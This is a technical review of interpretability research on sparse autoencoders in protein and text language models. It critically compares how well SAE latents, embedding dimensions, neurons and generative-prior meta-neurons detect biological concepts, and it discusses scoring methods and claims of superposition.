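Counting pairs favours the set with more units, almost regardless of their quality. Even if each of the 320 embedding dimensions had perfectly detected exactly one concept, the count would have been 320, about an eighth of the SAE's 2,548.

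The same results give very different ratios when expressed in other ways:

| Measure | SAE latents | Embedding dimensions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs in the best layer | 2,548 | 46 | 55 |
| Concepts with at least one match | 143 | 15 | 9.5 |
| Pairs per matched concept (approximate) | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Pairs per unit | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| Units with at least one match | under 20% | at most 14% | under 1.4 if the 46 pairs belong to 46 dimensions |

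With the later figure of 2,309, the ratio of pairs per unit falls to 1.6.

The ratio of 55 is roughly the product of two smaller ratios. The SAE matches about 9.5 times as many concepts, and it matches each of them about six times as often. Simon and Zou also attribute the gap to these two factors, and they explain the second by latents that pick out more specific qualities within one concept. For example, one of their kinase latents is active on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, the part of the enzyme that carries out the reaction, and two others are active at separate spots near the loop. Biologists may well find such distinctions useful, but having three kinase latents doesn't make kinases three times as detectable, and repeated matches of this kind account for a large part of the ratio.

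The ratio per unit has the opposite fault. Dividing by the number of latents penalises an SAE for every latent that responds to something Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate, even though finding such things is one purpose of training one. The number of other units also doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to know whether any single unit detects zinc fingers.

The number of concepts and the best score for each concept are better measures for that question. Simon and Zou also plotted the best scores, and latents had the stronger associations. Both measures still depend on how many units are searched. In the earlier example of units that each respond to one random protein family, the larger set was about 14 times as likely to match a given single-family concept, solely because of its size. That ratio is higher than the 9.5 found here.

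A comparison at equal size would use 320 latents drawn at random. On average, this sample would contribute about 80 pairs (2,548/32), compared with 46 for the embedding dimensions. The number of concepts it would cover depends on how the pairs are distributed among concepts. Suppose all 143 concepts had a match in that layer. If the pairs were spread evenly, with about 18 latents per concept, the sample would cover about 62 concepts. If one concept accounted for nearly all the pairs and each of the others had a single latent, the sample would cover about five. The embedding dimensions cover 15, which is between these two figures, so the published totals aren't enough to determine which set would cover more concepts.

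### Thresholds that suit latents

Simon and Zou's five activation thresholds suit a latent because it is exactly 0 at most residues, so even the lowest threshold, 0, picks out a small set of active residues. An embedding dimension normally has a nonzero value at every residue. After the rescaling, only its lowest value is 0, so a threshold of 0 counts it as active at practically every residue.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the values. Suppose that a dimension follows a bell curve over the 15 million or so residues in the sample. Its extremes would then lie about 5.3 standard deviations from the average, and the thresholds would fall as follows:

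| Threshold | Distance from the average, in standard deviations | Share of residues where the dimension is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | practically all |
| 0.15 | −3.7 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | +1.1 | 14% |
| 0.8 | +3.2 | 0.07% |

Most concepts cover far less than 14% of residues, and no threshold in the test turns a dimension on at between 0.07% and 14% of them. For example, a chemical modification might occur on 1% of residues, each a separate site, and a dimension might have its highest 1% of values exactly on those sites. At a threshold of 0.6, the dimension would be on at 14 times as many residues as it should be, so its F1 would be 0.13. At 0.8, it would be on at only 7% of the sites, and its F1 would be 0.14. A threshold in between would give an F1 of 1.0, but the test doesn't include one, so it fails a dimension that detects the modification perfectly.

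The same dimension would pass if the 1% consisted of long domains, because recall then requires only one active residue per domain. It could also pass for a very rare site, where a threshold of 0.8 would work. Under these assumptions, the gap in the grid matters for separate sites that cover between about 0.2% and 5% of residues, so it can't explain why the dimensions missed rare active sites.

Real embedding dimensions need not follow a bell curve, and rescaling by the minimum and maximum makes them sensitive to single outliers. If one residue had a value 20 standard deviations above the average and the lowest value were 5 below, a threshold of 0.15 would count the dimension as active at 89% of residues, and 0.5 would lie 7.5 standard deviations above the average, leaving no useful threshold. A fairer procedure would set the thresholds by rank, for example at each unit's highest 0.1%, 1%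 and 10% of values. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* later avoided the problem by using the AUC for latents, neurons and embedding dimensions.

All five thresholds are also one-sided, meaning a unit counts as on only when its value is high. This doesn't disadvantage latents, which can't be negative, but an embedding dimension can be unusually low at a concept as easily as unusually high. If a dimension had its lowest values in every zinc finger, it would be off in all of them and on nearly everywhere else, and its F1 for zinc fingers would be close to zero.

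The remedy is to score each dimension twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. That gives 640 candidates, still only a sixteenth of the dictionary's size. If concepts are as likely to lie at the low end of a dimension as at the high end, the 46 matches would roughly double. This would leave most of the 55-fold gap, but it could close much of the per-unit gap, which is only 1.7-fold.

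### Other protein studies

Onkar Gujral, Mihir Bafna, Eric Alm and Bonnie Berger of MIT compared sparse latents with neurons in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, working partly with one vector per protein instead of one per residue. MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* gives the example of 480 neurons expanded to 20,000 nodes, or about 42 per neuron. In this account, the neurons are the numbers that make up the protein's representation, so they too appear to be embedding dimensions.

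Gujral and colleagues took their labels from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary of protein functions and locations arranged from broad to specific. Many latents were closely associated with its terms at every level of the hierarchy. The researchers also had Anthropic's language model Claude compare the latents' activity with known facts about the proteins and describe each latent in plain English. They found sparse latents more interpretable than ESM-2's neurons for every SAE they trained, and also for their transcoders, which are similar networks that learn to predict the output of one part of the model from that part's input.

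That consistency is some evidence of an advantage, because it doesn't depend on choosing the best of many SAEs. But the labels can lead to double counting. A protein with a specific Gene Ontology term also has all the broader terms above it, so one good latent can be associated with a whole branch. Labels on whole proteins also don't show whether a unit detects a function or recognises a family whose members share that function. MIT CSAIL lists protein family first among the features the nodes were most likely to encode.

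Automated description also raises a problem of fairness, most clearly in Simon and Zou's version. For each latent, they gave Claude proteins with different levels of activation and asked it to describe what activates the latent. Claude then used the description to predict the latent's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.72 over 1,200 latents. They describe this test only for latents, so there is no comparable figure for embedding dimensions.

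Embedding dimensions would probably do badly, partly for a reason unrelated to meaning. A latent's highest value varies widely between proteins because the latent is often inactive throughout a protein. For the bell-shaped dimension above, however, the highest of 300 independent values almost always falls between 0.7 and 0.85, which leaves very little variation to predict. Good descriptions also can't replace matches with annotations as evidence, because in Simon and Zou's data, how well a latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept was almost unrelated to how well its description worked (correlation 0.11).

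In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Nithin Parsan and two co-authors applied the InterPLM scoring to ESM2-3B, a much larger model with 3 billion weights. They did not score neurons or embedding dimensions, but their study does show how much SAE scores can vary, because they also trained SAEs on ESM-2-8M, the model that Simon and Zou used. All the SAEs they compared had 20,480 latents, with about 100 active on each residue. TopK SAEs keep only the most active latents, and Matryoshka SAEs also require smaller, nested parts of the dictionary to rebuild the embedding on their own.

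| Language model and SAE | Matching pairs | Concepts matched, of 476 |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2-3B, Matryoshka | 2,677 | 233 |
| ESM2-3B, TopK | 2,461 | 233 |
| ESM-2-8M, TopK | 844 | 95 |
| ESM-2-8M, Matryoshka | 287 | 72 |

Dividing the counts for the two SAEs on ESM-2-8M by Simon and Zou's 46 would give ratios of 18 and 6 instead of 55, even though their dictionaries are twice as large as InterPLM's. These ratios are rough, since the protein and concept sets differ and Simon and Zou chose their SAEs by concept scores. The sparsity may also have been a poor fit for the small model, because 100 active latents is a lot for a 320-dimensional vector. Still, the reported advantage over embedding dimensions clearly depends on both the SAE and the language model.

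The number of pairs also varies more than the number of concepts. On ESM-2-8M, the TopK SAE has 2.9 times as many pairs as the Matryoshka SAE but only 1.3 times as many concepts.

With dictionaries of the same size, the number of concepts rose from 95 or fewer for ESM-2-8M to 233 for ESM2-3B. Parsan and his co-authors attribute this to the scale of the language model. But ESM2-3B has 2,560 embedding dimensions, eight times as many as ESM-2-8M, and some of the additional concepts might be visible in those dimensions directly. Without scores for the embedding dimensions, we can't separate the SAE's contribution to the 233 concepts from the language model's.

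### From the gap to superposition

In the abstract of their preprint, Simon and Zou wrote that the gap suggests that protein language models represent most concepts in superposition. Later papers state this without the caution. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* says that Simon and Zou's work revealed that most biological concepts exist in superposition. Bulloni and colleagues also write that SAEs have revealed superposition, which they explain as single neurons encoding several concepts at once.

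When a latent closely matches a concept, a single direction in the embedding space is enough to pick out that concept. For well over a hundred concepts, a latent passed the test but no embedding dimension did. The embedding therefore contains usable directions for these concepts that the test didn't find along any axis. Some of these concepts may lie along the low end of an axis or between two thresholds, but it is unlikely that all do.

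Superposition is a stronger claim because it also requires the directions to overlap. Embedding dimensions can fail the test completely even in a model where no directions overlap.

Take a space with 256 dimensions and 256 equally common concepts, exactly one of which is present at each residue. Give every concept its own direction, at right angles to all the others. If these directions lie along the axes, each dimension detects one concept with an F1 of 1.0. Now rotate the space so that every concept uses all 256 dimensions to the same extent, with a value of +1/16 or −1/16 in each. A typical dimension is then positive for 128 of the concepts. Its precision for any one of them is 1/128, and its F1 is

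$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\tfrac{1}{128}\cdot 1}{\tfrac{1}{128}+1}=\frac{2}{129}\approx 0.016.$$

Suppose a model represents 256 concepts along 256 orthogonal directions, which are rotated relative to its 256 embedding dimensions. Each dimension would respond to dozens of unrelated concepts and match none of them. There would be no superposition, because 256 directions fit into 256 dimensions without overlapping. An SAE that learned the rotated directions would match all 256 concepts.

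Concepts in the residual stream may not align with single embedding dimensions. Each layer reads the embedding through weight matrices that can compensate for a rotation, so aligning concepts with the axes gives the model little advantage. In the feedforward blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes it more useful for single neurons to represent single properties. A comparison with feedforward neurons would therefore be more informative than one with embedding dimensions.

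The number of matched concepts doesn't require superposition either. Simon and Zou's latents matched 143 concepts, which can fit in 320 dimensions without it. ESM-2 surely represents many things that Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate, so the total number of concepts may well exceed 320, but the matches don't show that.

Counting latents instead of concepts would give a number above 320, but it isn't clear that each latent stands for a separate property of the model. Several latents can share one concept, as the kinase latents do. Parsan and his co-authors list as a limitation that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so a dictionary is not a fixed list of what the model represents. A single latent may also mix several concepts. *ProtSAE* describes this as a common problem in ordinary SAEs, even though SAEs are supposed to fix it in neurons.

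How well an SAE reconstructs the embedding is more direct evidence about superposition than its annotation matches are. Simon and Zou replaced the embeddings in one layer at a time with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much this harmed ESM-2's predictions of amino acids. Their six SAEs scored between 98.4% and 100%, where 0% corresponds to replacing the embeddings with zeros and 100% to leaving them unchanged. Such scores would support the idea that the embedding is a sum of a few directions from a large set if only a handful of latents were active on each residue. They would be very weak evidence if several hundred were active, because 320 independent directions can reconstruct any vector of 320 numbers exactly.

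A trained SAE with only 320 latents would separate the effect of learned directions from the effect of a larger dictionary. If it matched many more concepts than the embedding dimensions did, most of the gap would come from the angle of the axes, as in the rotated example. If it matched about 15 concepts and the count rose only as the dictionary grew, dictionary size would matter more, either because the model represents more properties than it has dimensions or because a larger search finds more matches. Simon and Zou already included a network of this size in their comparison, but with identity matrices in place of learned weights.

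## Does the advantage hold when every kind of unit takes the same test?

Simon and Zou counted 2,548 matches for latents and 46 for embedding dimensions, but their thresholds and counting rules favoured latents. In *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, Daniel Hinjos and Lucía Urcelay used the same procedure to test latents, feedforward neurons, embedding dimensions and a fourth kind of unit from their own model. On average, the best latent for a concept was only slightly better than the best embedding dimension in ESM-2-8M, and no better in ESM-2-650M.

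### One procedure for four kinds of unit

Hinjos and Urcelay fixed the list of concepts before they scored any unit. They took concepts from the annotations on a sample of up to 20,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and kept those with more than 25 labelled domains or more than 1,500 labelled residues. Each concept also needed at least 500 labelled residues in the test half of the proteins. They excluded concepts that only name an amino acid, because the input already identifies every amino acid. This left 110 concepts, 92 of them domains or motifs.

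For each concept, they chose one unit of each kind as follows:

1. On the training half, compare each unit's average activation on labelled residues with its average on unlabelled residues of the same proteins. Keep the 512 units with the largest difference in either direction.
2. Fit a logistic regression to each of these units alone. Choose the unit with the highest AUC in five-fold cross-validation, which fits on four fifths of the training data and scores on the remaining fifth, five times over.
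3. Report the AUC of the chosen unit on the test half.

A logistic regression with one input can reverse the order of the residues but can't otherwise change it. Step 2 therefore only selects a unit and sets whether high or low values indicate the concept.

The latents come from the SAEs that Simon and Zou released for layer 4 of ESM-2-8M and layer 18 of ESM-2-650M. The fourth kind of unit comes from a generative latent prior, a network that learns what a language model's embeddings typically look like. In training, Hinjos and Urcelay mix an embedding $\mathbf{h}$ with random noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$,

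$$\mathbf{h}_t=(1-t)\,\mathbf{h}+t\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon},$$

and the network learns to predict $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}-\mathbf{h}$ from the mixture and the noise level $t$. It can then turn pure noise into a realistic embedding in small steps. The training objective has no sparsity penalty and, like an SAE's, no biological labels. The network has 24 blocks, and Hinjos and Urcelay call the intermediate values in these blocks meta-neurons.

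Meta-neurons have an advantage in this comparison because there are so many of them. For ESM-2-8M, each block has 1,280 meta-neurons, which Hinjos and Urcelay read at three noise levels. This gives about 92,000 candidates, compared with 10,240 latents and 320 embedding dimensions. They acknowledge that their pool is the largest. The network that produces the meta-neurons has 80 million weights, ten times as many as ESM-2-8M.

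The shortlist in step 1 also treats the units differently. It automatically keeps all 320 embedding dimensions of ESM-2-8M but removes 95% of the latents. Because it compares average activations instead of AUCs, it can discard a latent with small values even if that latent ranks residues very well.

### The scores

Besides the 110 concepts, Hinjos and Urcelay tested ten whole-protein properties that can be computed directly from the sequence, such as molecular weight and average hydrophobicity. For these, they averaged each unit's activation over the protein and measured its rank correlation with the property, where 1 means perfect agreement.

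| Kind of unit | Mean AUC, 110 concepts, ESM-2-8M | Same, ESM-2-650M | Mean rank correlation, 10 properties, ESM-2-8M | Same, ESM-2-650M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.845 | 0.872 | 0.602 | 0.569 |
| Feedforward neurons | 0.877 | 0.850 | 0.563 | 0.373 |
| Embedding dimensions | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.478 | 0.373 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.555 |

On the concepts, SAE latents score 0.012 higher than embedding dimensions in the small model, ESM-2-8M, and the same in the large one. Feedforward neurons score 0.032 higher than latents in the small model and 0.022 lower in the large one. So in ESM-2-8M, the model's own neurons individually detect the concepts better than SAE latents do.

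Meta-neurons score highest overall on the concepts in both models. In ESM-2-8M, they beat the best latent on 104 of the 110 concepts, the best feedforward neuron on 92 and the best embedding dimension on 106. The paper's text gives their average lead over latents in ESM-2-650M as 0.048, but the mean scores differ by 0.060.

Latents clearly beat embedding dimensions on the whole-protein properties, but some of that lead may come from uninteresting latents. For example, a latent might be active only at the first residue of every protein, always with the same value. Averaging over residues divides this value by the protein's length, so the average would order proteins perfectly by length and almost perfectly by molecular weight.

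### Why the gap is so much smaller

Embedding dimensions no longer face two of the handicaps they had in Simon and Zou's test, because the AUC needs no threshold and the logistic regression accepts either sign. The dimension from the earlier example, which detected a chemical modification perfectly but had a best F1 of 0.14, has an AUC of 1.0.

Averaging the best F1 for each concept is also less sensitive to small differences than counting the concepts that pass a threshold. If latents had an F1 of 0.52 for every concept and embedding dimensions had 0.48, a threshold of 0.5 would pass every concept for latents and none for dimensions, while the averages would differ by only 0.04. And since only the best unit of each kind counts for each concept, the SAE gets no extra credit for having 18 latents that match the same domain.

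Taking the unlabelled residues from the same proteins makes the test harder for all units, but especially for family-wide ones, whose AUC drops to 0.5. Adams and colleagues found many family-specific latents in their SAEs, and any that are on throughout a protein can't raise the SAE's score on this test.

One further change works against latents, and it isn't a correction of any unfairness. InterPLM's recall counts a domain as found if the latent is active anywhere in it, whereas the AUC counts every residue. For a unit that is simply on or off, with $a$ the share of labelled residues where it is on and $b$ the share of unlabelled ones,

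$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(a-b).$$

Simon and Zou's recombinase latent has a domain-adjusted F1 of 1.0 but an AUC of only 0.506. An on-off unit would have to be active on at least 69% of the labelled residues to reach the latents' average AUC of 0.845.

F1 with domain-level recall therefore selects latents that precisely mark a spot, while the AUC selects latents that are broadly active across a domain. Hinjos and Urcelay did not compute the domain-adjusted F1 for their full set of concepts, and they caution that the ranking of the four kinds of unit might depend on the score.

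### Domains and chemical modifications

The tie at 0.872 in ESM-2-650M is the sum of differences in opposite directions, as the averages by category make clear:

| Category (number of concepts) | Latents, ESM-2-8M | Dimensions, ESM-2-8M | Latents, ESM-2-650M | Dimensions, ESM-2-650M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains and motifs (92) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Chemical modifications (9) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
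| Transit peptides (3) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Helices, strands, turns and coiled coils (4) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Active sites (2) | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

For domains in the larger model, single embedding dimensions score slightly higher than latents. The difference is extreme for the protein kinase domain, where the best dimension scores 0.984 and the best latent 0.786. A latent that marks one helix near the catalytic loop can't rank the other residues of a kinase, so the formula above probably explains much of this difference.

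Chemical modifications affect single residues, so a latent is not penalized for activating at only one position. But as with phosphotyrosine, a latent that only detects the amino acid can match these labels. For acetyllysine, a modified form of lysine, a unit that activated at every lysine would have an AUC of about 0.97. The best latent in ESM-2-8M scores 0.958, which could come from detecting lysine alone.

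Hinjos and Urcelay removed the concepts that name an amino acid, but the nine modification labels restore much of that information. In ESM-2-650M, the best latent scores 0.945 for acetyllysine, while the best embedding dimension scores 0.695. The simplest explanation is that the SAE has a latent that detects lysine well and no single embedding dimension does. Without the nine modifications, embedding dimensions in the larger model would outscore latents, 0.882 to 0.866.

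### What a high AUC can hide

The AUC does not depend on how rare a concept is. Suppose that a unit has an AUC of 0.95 and that its values for labelled and unlabelled residues follow two bell curves of equal width. If the cut-off is set so that half of the labelled residues exceed it, 1% of the unlabelled residues do too. In proteins where a domain covers a quarter of the residues, 94% of the residues above that cut-off belong to the domain.

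A researcher might apply the same unit to a whole database in which one protein in a thousand has the domain. If unlabelled residues elsewhere in the database behave like those in the test, only about 1% of the residues above the cut-off would belong to the domain. The unit would then be almost useless for annotating new proteins, even though its AUC would still be 0.95.

The test may also underestimate false alarms in other proteins, because Hinjos and Urcelay drew all unlabelled residues from proteins that carry the concept. Transit peptides, for example, always lie at the start of a protein. If each were 50 residues long, a unit that was on at the first 50 residues of every protein would have a perfect AUC, even though it would be on just as strongly in proteins with no transit peptide. The best latent in ESM-2-8M scores 0.951 for chloroplast transit peptides, but measuring how much of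 that comes from position would require a comparison with proteins that lack them.

In other cases, the same rule gives a good detector a low score. Swiss-Prot numbers repeated domains, and at least 16 of the 110 concepts are numbered copies, such as "EF-hand 1" (an EF-hand is a small domain that binds calcium). In a protein of 150 residues with four EF-hands of 36 residues each, a perfect EF-hand detector is active at all 36 residues of the first copy and at 108 of the 114 residues that don't carry the label "EF-hand 1". Its AUC is 0.53. For this concept, the best latent in ESM-2-8M scores 0.601 and the best embedding dimension 0.625, which may mean only that neither distinguishes the first copy from the others.

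### Concentration and content

A unit can score higher on this test than the others without containing any information that they lack together. Suppose five latents are each active on a different fifth of a domain's residues and nowhere else. By the formula above, the best single latent has an AUC of 0.6, while the sum of the five has an AUC of 1.0. The SAE contains all the information about the domain but spreads it over five latents. A single unit that was active on the whole domain would contain the same information in one place.

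Strictly speaking, neither a latent nor a meta-neuron can add information about the protein, because the SAE and the generative prior both get that information only from the embedding. They can only make it easier to read. For the concepts on which a meta-neuron beat the best latent, Hinjos and Urcelay ran two tests of whether the SAE had already made the same information readable.

One test used linear regression to predict the winning meta-neuron from all 10,240 latents. On held-out data, the median $R^2$ (the share of the meta-neuron's variation that the prediction accounts for) was 0.76 for ESM-2-8M and 0.73 for ESM-2-650M. So the meta-neurons are largely weighted sums of latents.

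This result is less demanding than it sounds. For any direction $\mathbf{w}$ in the embedding space, the SAE's decoder formula gives

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{b}_d+\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i),$$

so anything that is linear in the embedding is also close to linear in the latents, as long as the SAE reconstructs well. A regression on the 320 raw embedding dimensions might have reached a similar $R^2$. Without that figure, the test can't credit the dictionary in particular.

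The other test limited the number of latents. Hinjos and Urcelay took the latents that differed most between labelled and unlabelled residues and fitted a joint logistic regression to the top 2, 5, 10 or 20. They then recorded the smallest number that equalled the meta-neuron's AUC on the test half.

| Latents needed to equal the meta-neuron | Concepts, ESM-2-8M | Concepts, ESM-2-650M |
|---|---|---|
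| 2 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 23 | 43 |
| 10 | 36 | 32 |
| 20 | 28 | 12 |
| 20 were not enough | 10 | 4 |

Combining up to 20 latents was enough to match the meta-neuron for 94 of 104 concepts in the small model and 101 of 105 in the large one. For protein kinases in ESM-2-650M, the best single latent has an AUC of 0.786, but ten latents together match the meta-neuron's 0.993. This second test is good support for Hinjos and Urcelay's conclusion that the meta-neurons' advantage is mostly concentration, meaning that one meta-neuron holds information that is spread across several latents.

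Where 20 latents fell short, the median shortfall was only about 0.004. The exception in ESM-2-8M is the label for active-site residues that accept a proton, where the gap is 0.171. The meta-neuron scores 0.803 on this label, so the joint regression on 20 latents can't have scored above 0.632. The best single latent scores 0.715, so the 20 must have been badly chosen or badly fitted. A single embedding dimension scores 0.817, so the information isn't hard to reach.

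The two tests can also give conflicting results. For disulfide bonds in ESM-2-8M, the full dictionary predicts the meta-neuron with an $R^2$ of 0.958, but the top 20 latents don't match the meta-neuron's AUC. For the SH2 domain, which binds phosphotyrosine, ten latents are enough to match the AUC even though the $R^2$ is only 0.169, so a dictionary can perform as well as a unit on a concept without reproducing the unit.

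Hinjos and Urcelay ran joint regressions only on latents. Running them on the top 20 embedding dimensions as well would be easy, and it would test the value of SAEs more directly than the comparison with meta-neurons does. If those dimensions equalled the meta-neurons about as often as the latents did, the SAE would have concentrated no information.

Hinjos and Urcelay also tried to use latents to add a concept to a protein. They held one latent at a fixed value while ESM-2-8M resampled the amino acids of short random sequences, and kept the best of 100 attempts. Their zinc-finger latent had an F1 of 0.907, the highest of the four they tried, but it never produced a complete zinc-finger motif, even at eight times its usual maximum. A helix latent did raise the share of residues in helices, from 54% to 73%. They point out that a zinc finger needs two cysteines and two histidines at the right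 distances, and that steering each residue separately can't coordinate this. The failure may therefore be due more to the method than to the latent, but a high detection score didn't guarantee control.

### Probes on the whole representation

If the question is only about content, there is no need to choose single units. Researchers can train a linear probe, such as a logistic regression, on all the latents and another on the raw embedding, and compare the two. Adams and colleagues did this for several layers of ESM-2-650M, on four tasks:

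- whether a residue belongs to a helix, a strand or neither
- where in the cell a protein resides
- how stable a protein is when heated, from melting temperatures for 48,000 proteins
- whether hamster ovary cells, a standard production line for therapeutic proteins, can make a given human protein

Adams and colleagues kept similar sequences on the same side of the split, with a limit of 25% or 40% identity for three of the tasks. Probes on latents and probes on embeddings performed about equally well in all layers, but for helices and strands, the probes on latents did better in most layers. They attribute this to the many latents for such structures.

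The decoder formula predicts that linear probes will perform roughly equally on the embedding and the latents, because a linear probe on the embedding has a close equivalent on the latents. Probes on the latents can also do better, since an SAE applies a nonlinear function and gives the probe more inputs.

The helix result is a clear case of a concept that the model encodes but doesn't concentrate in one latent. In Hinjos and Urcelay's test of the same language model with different SAEs, the best single latent scored 0.553 for helices and 0.555 for strands, barely above chance. Adams and colleagues found separate latents for the start of a helix, for buried helices and for helices of a certain length. Each covers a small part of the concept, and a probe can combine them.

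*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of this kind, uses text models and 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Its probes are trained on the internal vectors of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, at the last word fragment of each text. The SAE probes use the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differ most between the two classes. The probes on raw vectors use five methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

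With many tasks and methods, it is easy to find some tasks on which SAEs win. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the best method for each task on validation data and then scoring it on test data. They did this once with only the five raw-vector methods and once with SAE probes added. When SAE probes were available, they were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower.

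SAEs might help when data are poor, since a few meaningful latents leave less room for overfitting. Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes with as few as two training examples, classes as uneven as 5 to 95, and wrong labels on up to half the examples. On average, the probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. They also often did worse than plain logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as in language.

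One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room". The eight latents that best separated the classes included one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent that another language model ranked most relevant raised the AUC on texts in other languages by 0.024. A latent can thus differ strongly between labelled and unlabelled examples because of an accident in the data, and a latent could match a protein annotation through the same kind of accident.

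Results for biological models are less uniform. *VFUSE* covers two models that predict and design protein structures. Its probes for hazardous designs worked significantly better on latents than on the original vectors, but only in certain blocks. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, an SAE broke down the embeddings of a specialised protein model without loss of predictive performance. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding viral DNA in bacterial genomes, a single latent of the genome model Evo 2 did slightly worse than a full classifier trained on the same model.

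SAEs can still help explain predictions when performance is equal. Adams and colleagues used the weights of their probes to find latents for known causes of heat stability and cell location, which is difficult with raw dimensions. This benefit depends on the latents' labels being right.

### Readable dimensions in language models

Hinjos and Urcelay's scores suggest that single embedding dimensions in protein models carry more readable information than the 46 matches implied. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) make a stronger claim for text models in *The Signs Were Always There*, arguing that researchers can read concepts directly from the signs of raw dimensions, without a dictionary.

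They passed each token (a word or word fragment) through a model on its own and recorded only whether each embedding dimension was positive or negative. For a concept such as "animal", with 50 example tokens, they scored each dimension by

$$\text{score}=\frac{1+|p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}|}{2},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of example tokens with a positive sign and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share among the rest of the vocabulary. This is the AUC of the sign, with either polarity allowed.

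Across about 175 concepts in four language models, the best dimension for each concept scored 0.854 to 0.877 on average. To build a null for the maximum, Nalagatla and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 50 tokens, searched all dimensions again for each set, and took the 95th percentile of the best scores, which was between 0.631 and 0.651. Almost all of the concepts scored well above this threshold. In models with random weights, at most 11 of the 175 concepts had a dimension that reached 0.75.

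These figures are good evidence that single dimensions carry information about concepts, but not that a dimension is a usable detector. The average score for Mistral 7B is 0.854. At that score, even if all 50 example tokens have the right sign in a dimension, 29% of the other tokens must have it too. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, that is more than 9,000 false positives for 50 true positives.

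Nalagatla and colleagues built better detectors by combining all dimensions with a score of at least 0.75 and counting how many had the expected sign. In Gemma 3-4B, this count had an AUC of 0.990 on held-out tokens for 153 concepts, compared with 0.971 for the best single SAE latent, and it had the higher AUC for 113 of the concepts. But the count combines a median of 41 dimensions, so this comparison is between a group of dimensions and one latent. The best single dimension in the same layer averaged 0.877, well below the best latent, although that figure ignores how large the values are. In this text model, the SAE seems to concentrate concepts more than the raw dimensions do.

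The same pattern appears for whole documents, where an untrained dictionary also contains the relevant information but needs more entries to match an SAE. Nalagatla and colleagues built a dictionary of 16,000 sign patterns from the model's output weights, without training, and compared it with an SAE of similar size on four classification datasets. With one entry from each dictionary, accuracy was 0.837 for the sign patterns and 0.891 for the SAE. With 50 entries from each, it was 0.946 for the sign patterns and 0.944 for the SAE.

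Most of these tests use isolated tokens, where concepts are easier to separate than in running text. In running text, the average AUC of the combined dimensions ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the model.

Nalagatla and colleagues go further and conclude that the concepts line up with the axes, so no rotation is necessary. One of their arguments is that a small neural network, which can combine dimensions in complicated ways, did no better than logistic regression. But logistic regression also combines dimensions, by taking a weighted sum. After a rotation of the whole embedding space, it could find equally good weights for the new dimensions. Its success therefore shows that a concept has a direction, but not that the direction lies along an axis. A direct test would be to rotate the embeddings at random and repeat the search for the best single dimension. If the rotated dimensions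 also scored about 0.87, the original axes would have no special role.

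## Why do untrained language models yield latents that look interpretable?

A language model with random weights has learned nothing about text. If an SAE trained on such a model still gives latents that people can explain, then explainable latents in a trained model are weaker evidence that the model learned anything in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and untrained text models and found that the usual automatic scores for explanations were about the same for both.

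*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* was posted in January 2025 and later renamed *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title makes a narrower claim, about the scores instead of the SAEs, and the experiment supports it much better than the original claim.

### Five versions of one model

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of text models whose developers also released the weights from before training. They compared five versions of each model size, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The versions differ in their weights and in their input vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network.

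| Version | Weights inside the network | Input vector of a token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, input vectors kept | Redrawn from a bell curve with the mean and variance of each original matrix | Learned |
| Re-randomised throughout | Redrawn in the same way | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Step 0 | Those from before training | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
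| Noise input | Learned | A new random vector at every occurrence |

Redrawing a trained model's weights at random with the same variance preserves their scale, which training can change a lot. On several measures of SAE quality, these re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model (step 0) did, and Heap and colleagues suspect that scale is the reason. Comparing the trained model only with step 0 would therefore mix the effect of losing what the model learned with the effect of changing the size of its weights.

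For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 latents per embedding dimension, with a total of 32 latents active on each token. Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 embedding dimensions, so the SAE for each layer they studied had 262,144 latents.

They then drew 100 latents at random from each SAE and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short explanation of each from texts that activated it. They tested the explanations with a method called fuzzing. They marked tokens in other texts, some where the latent was active and some where it was zero, and had Llama use the explanation to judge which marks were correct. They scored the results by AUC.

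### The scores

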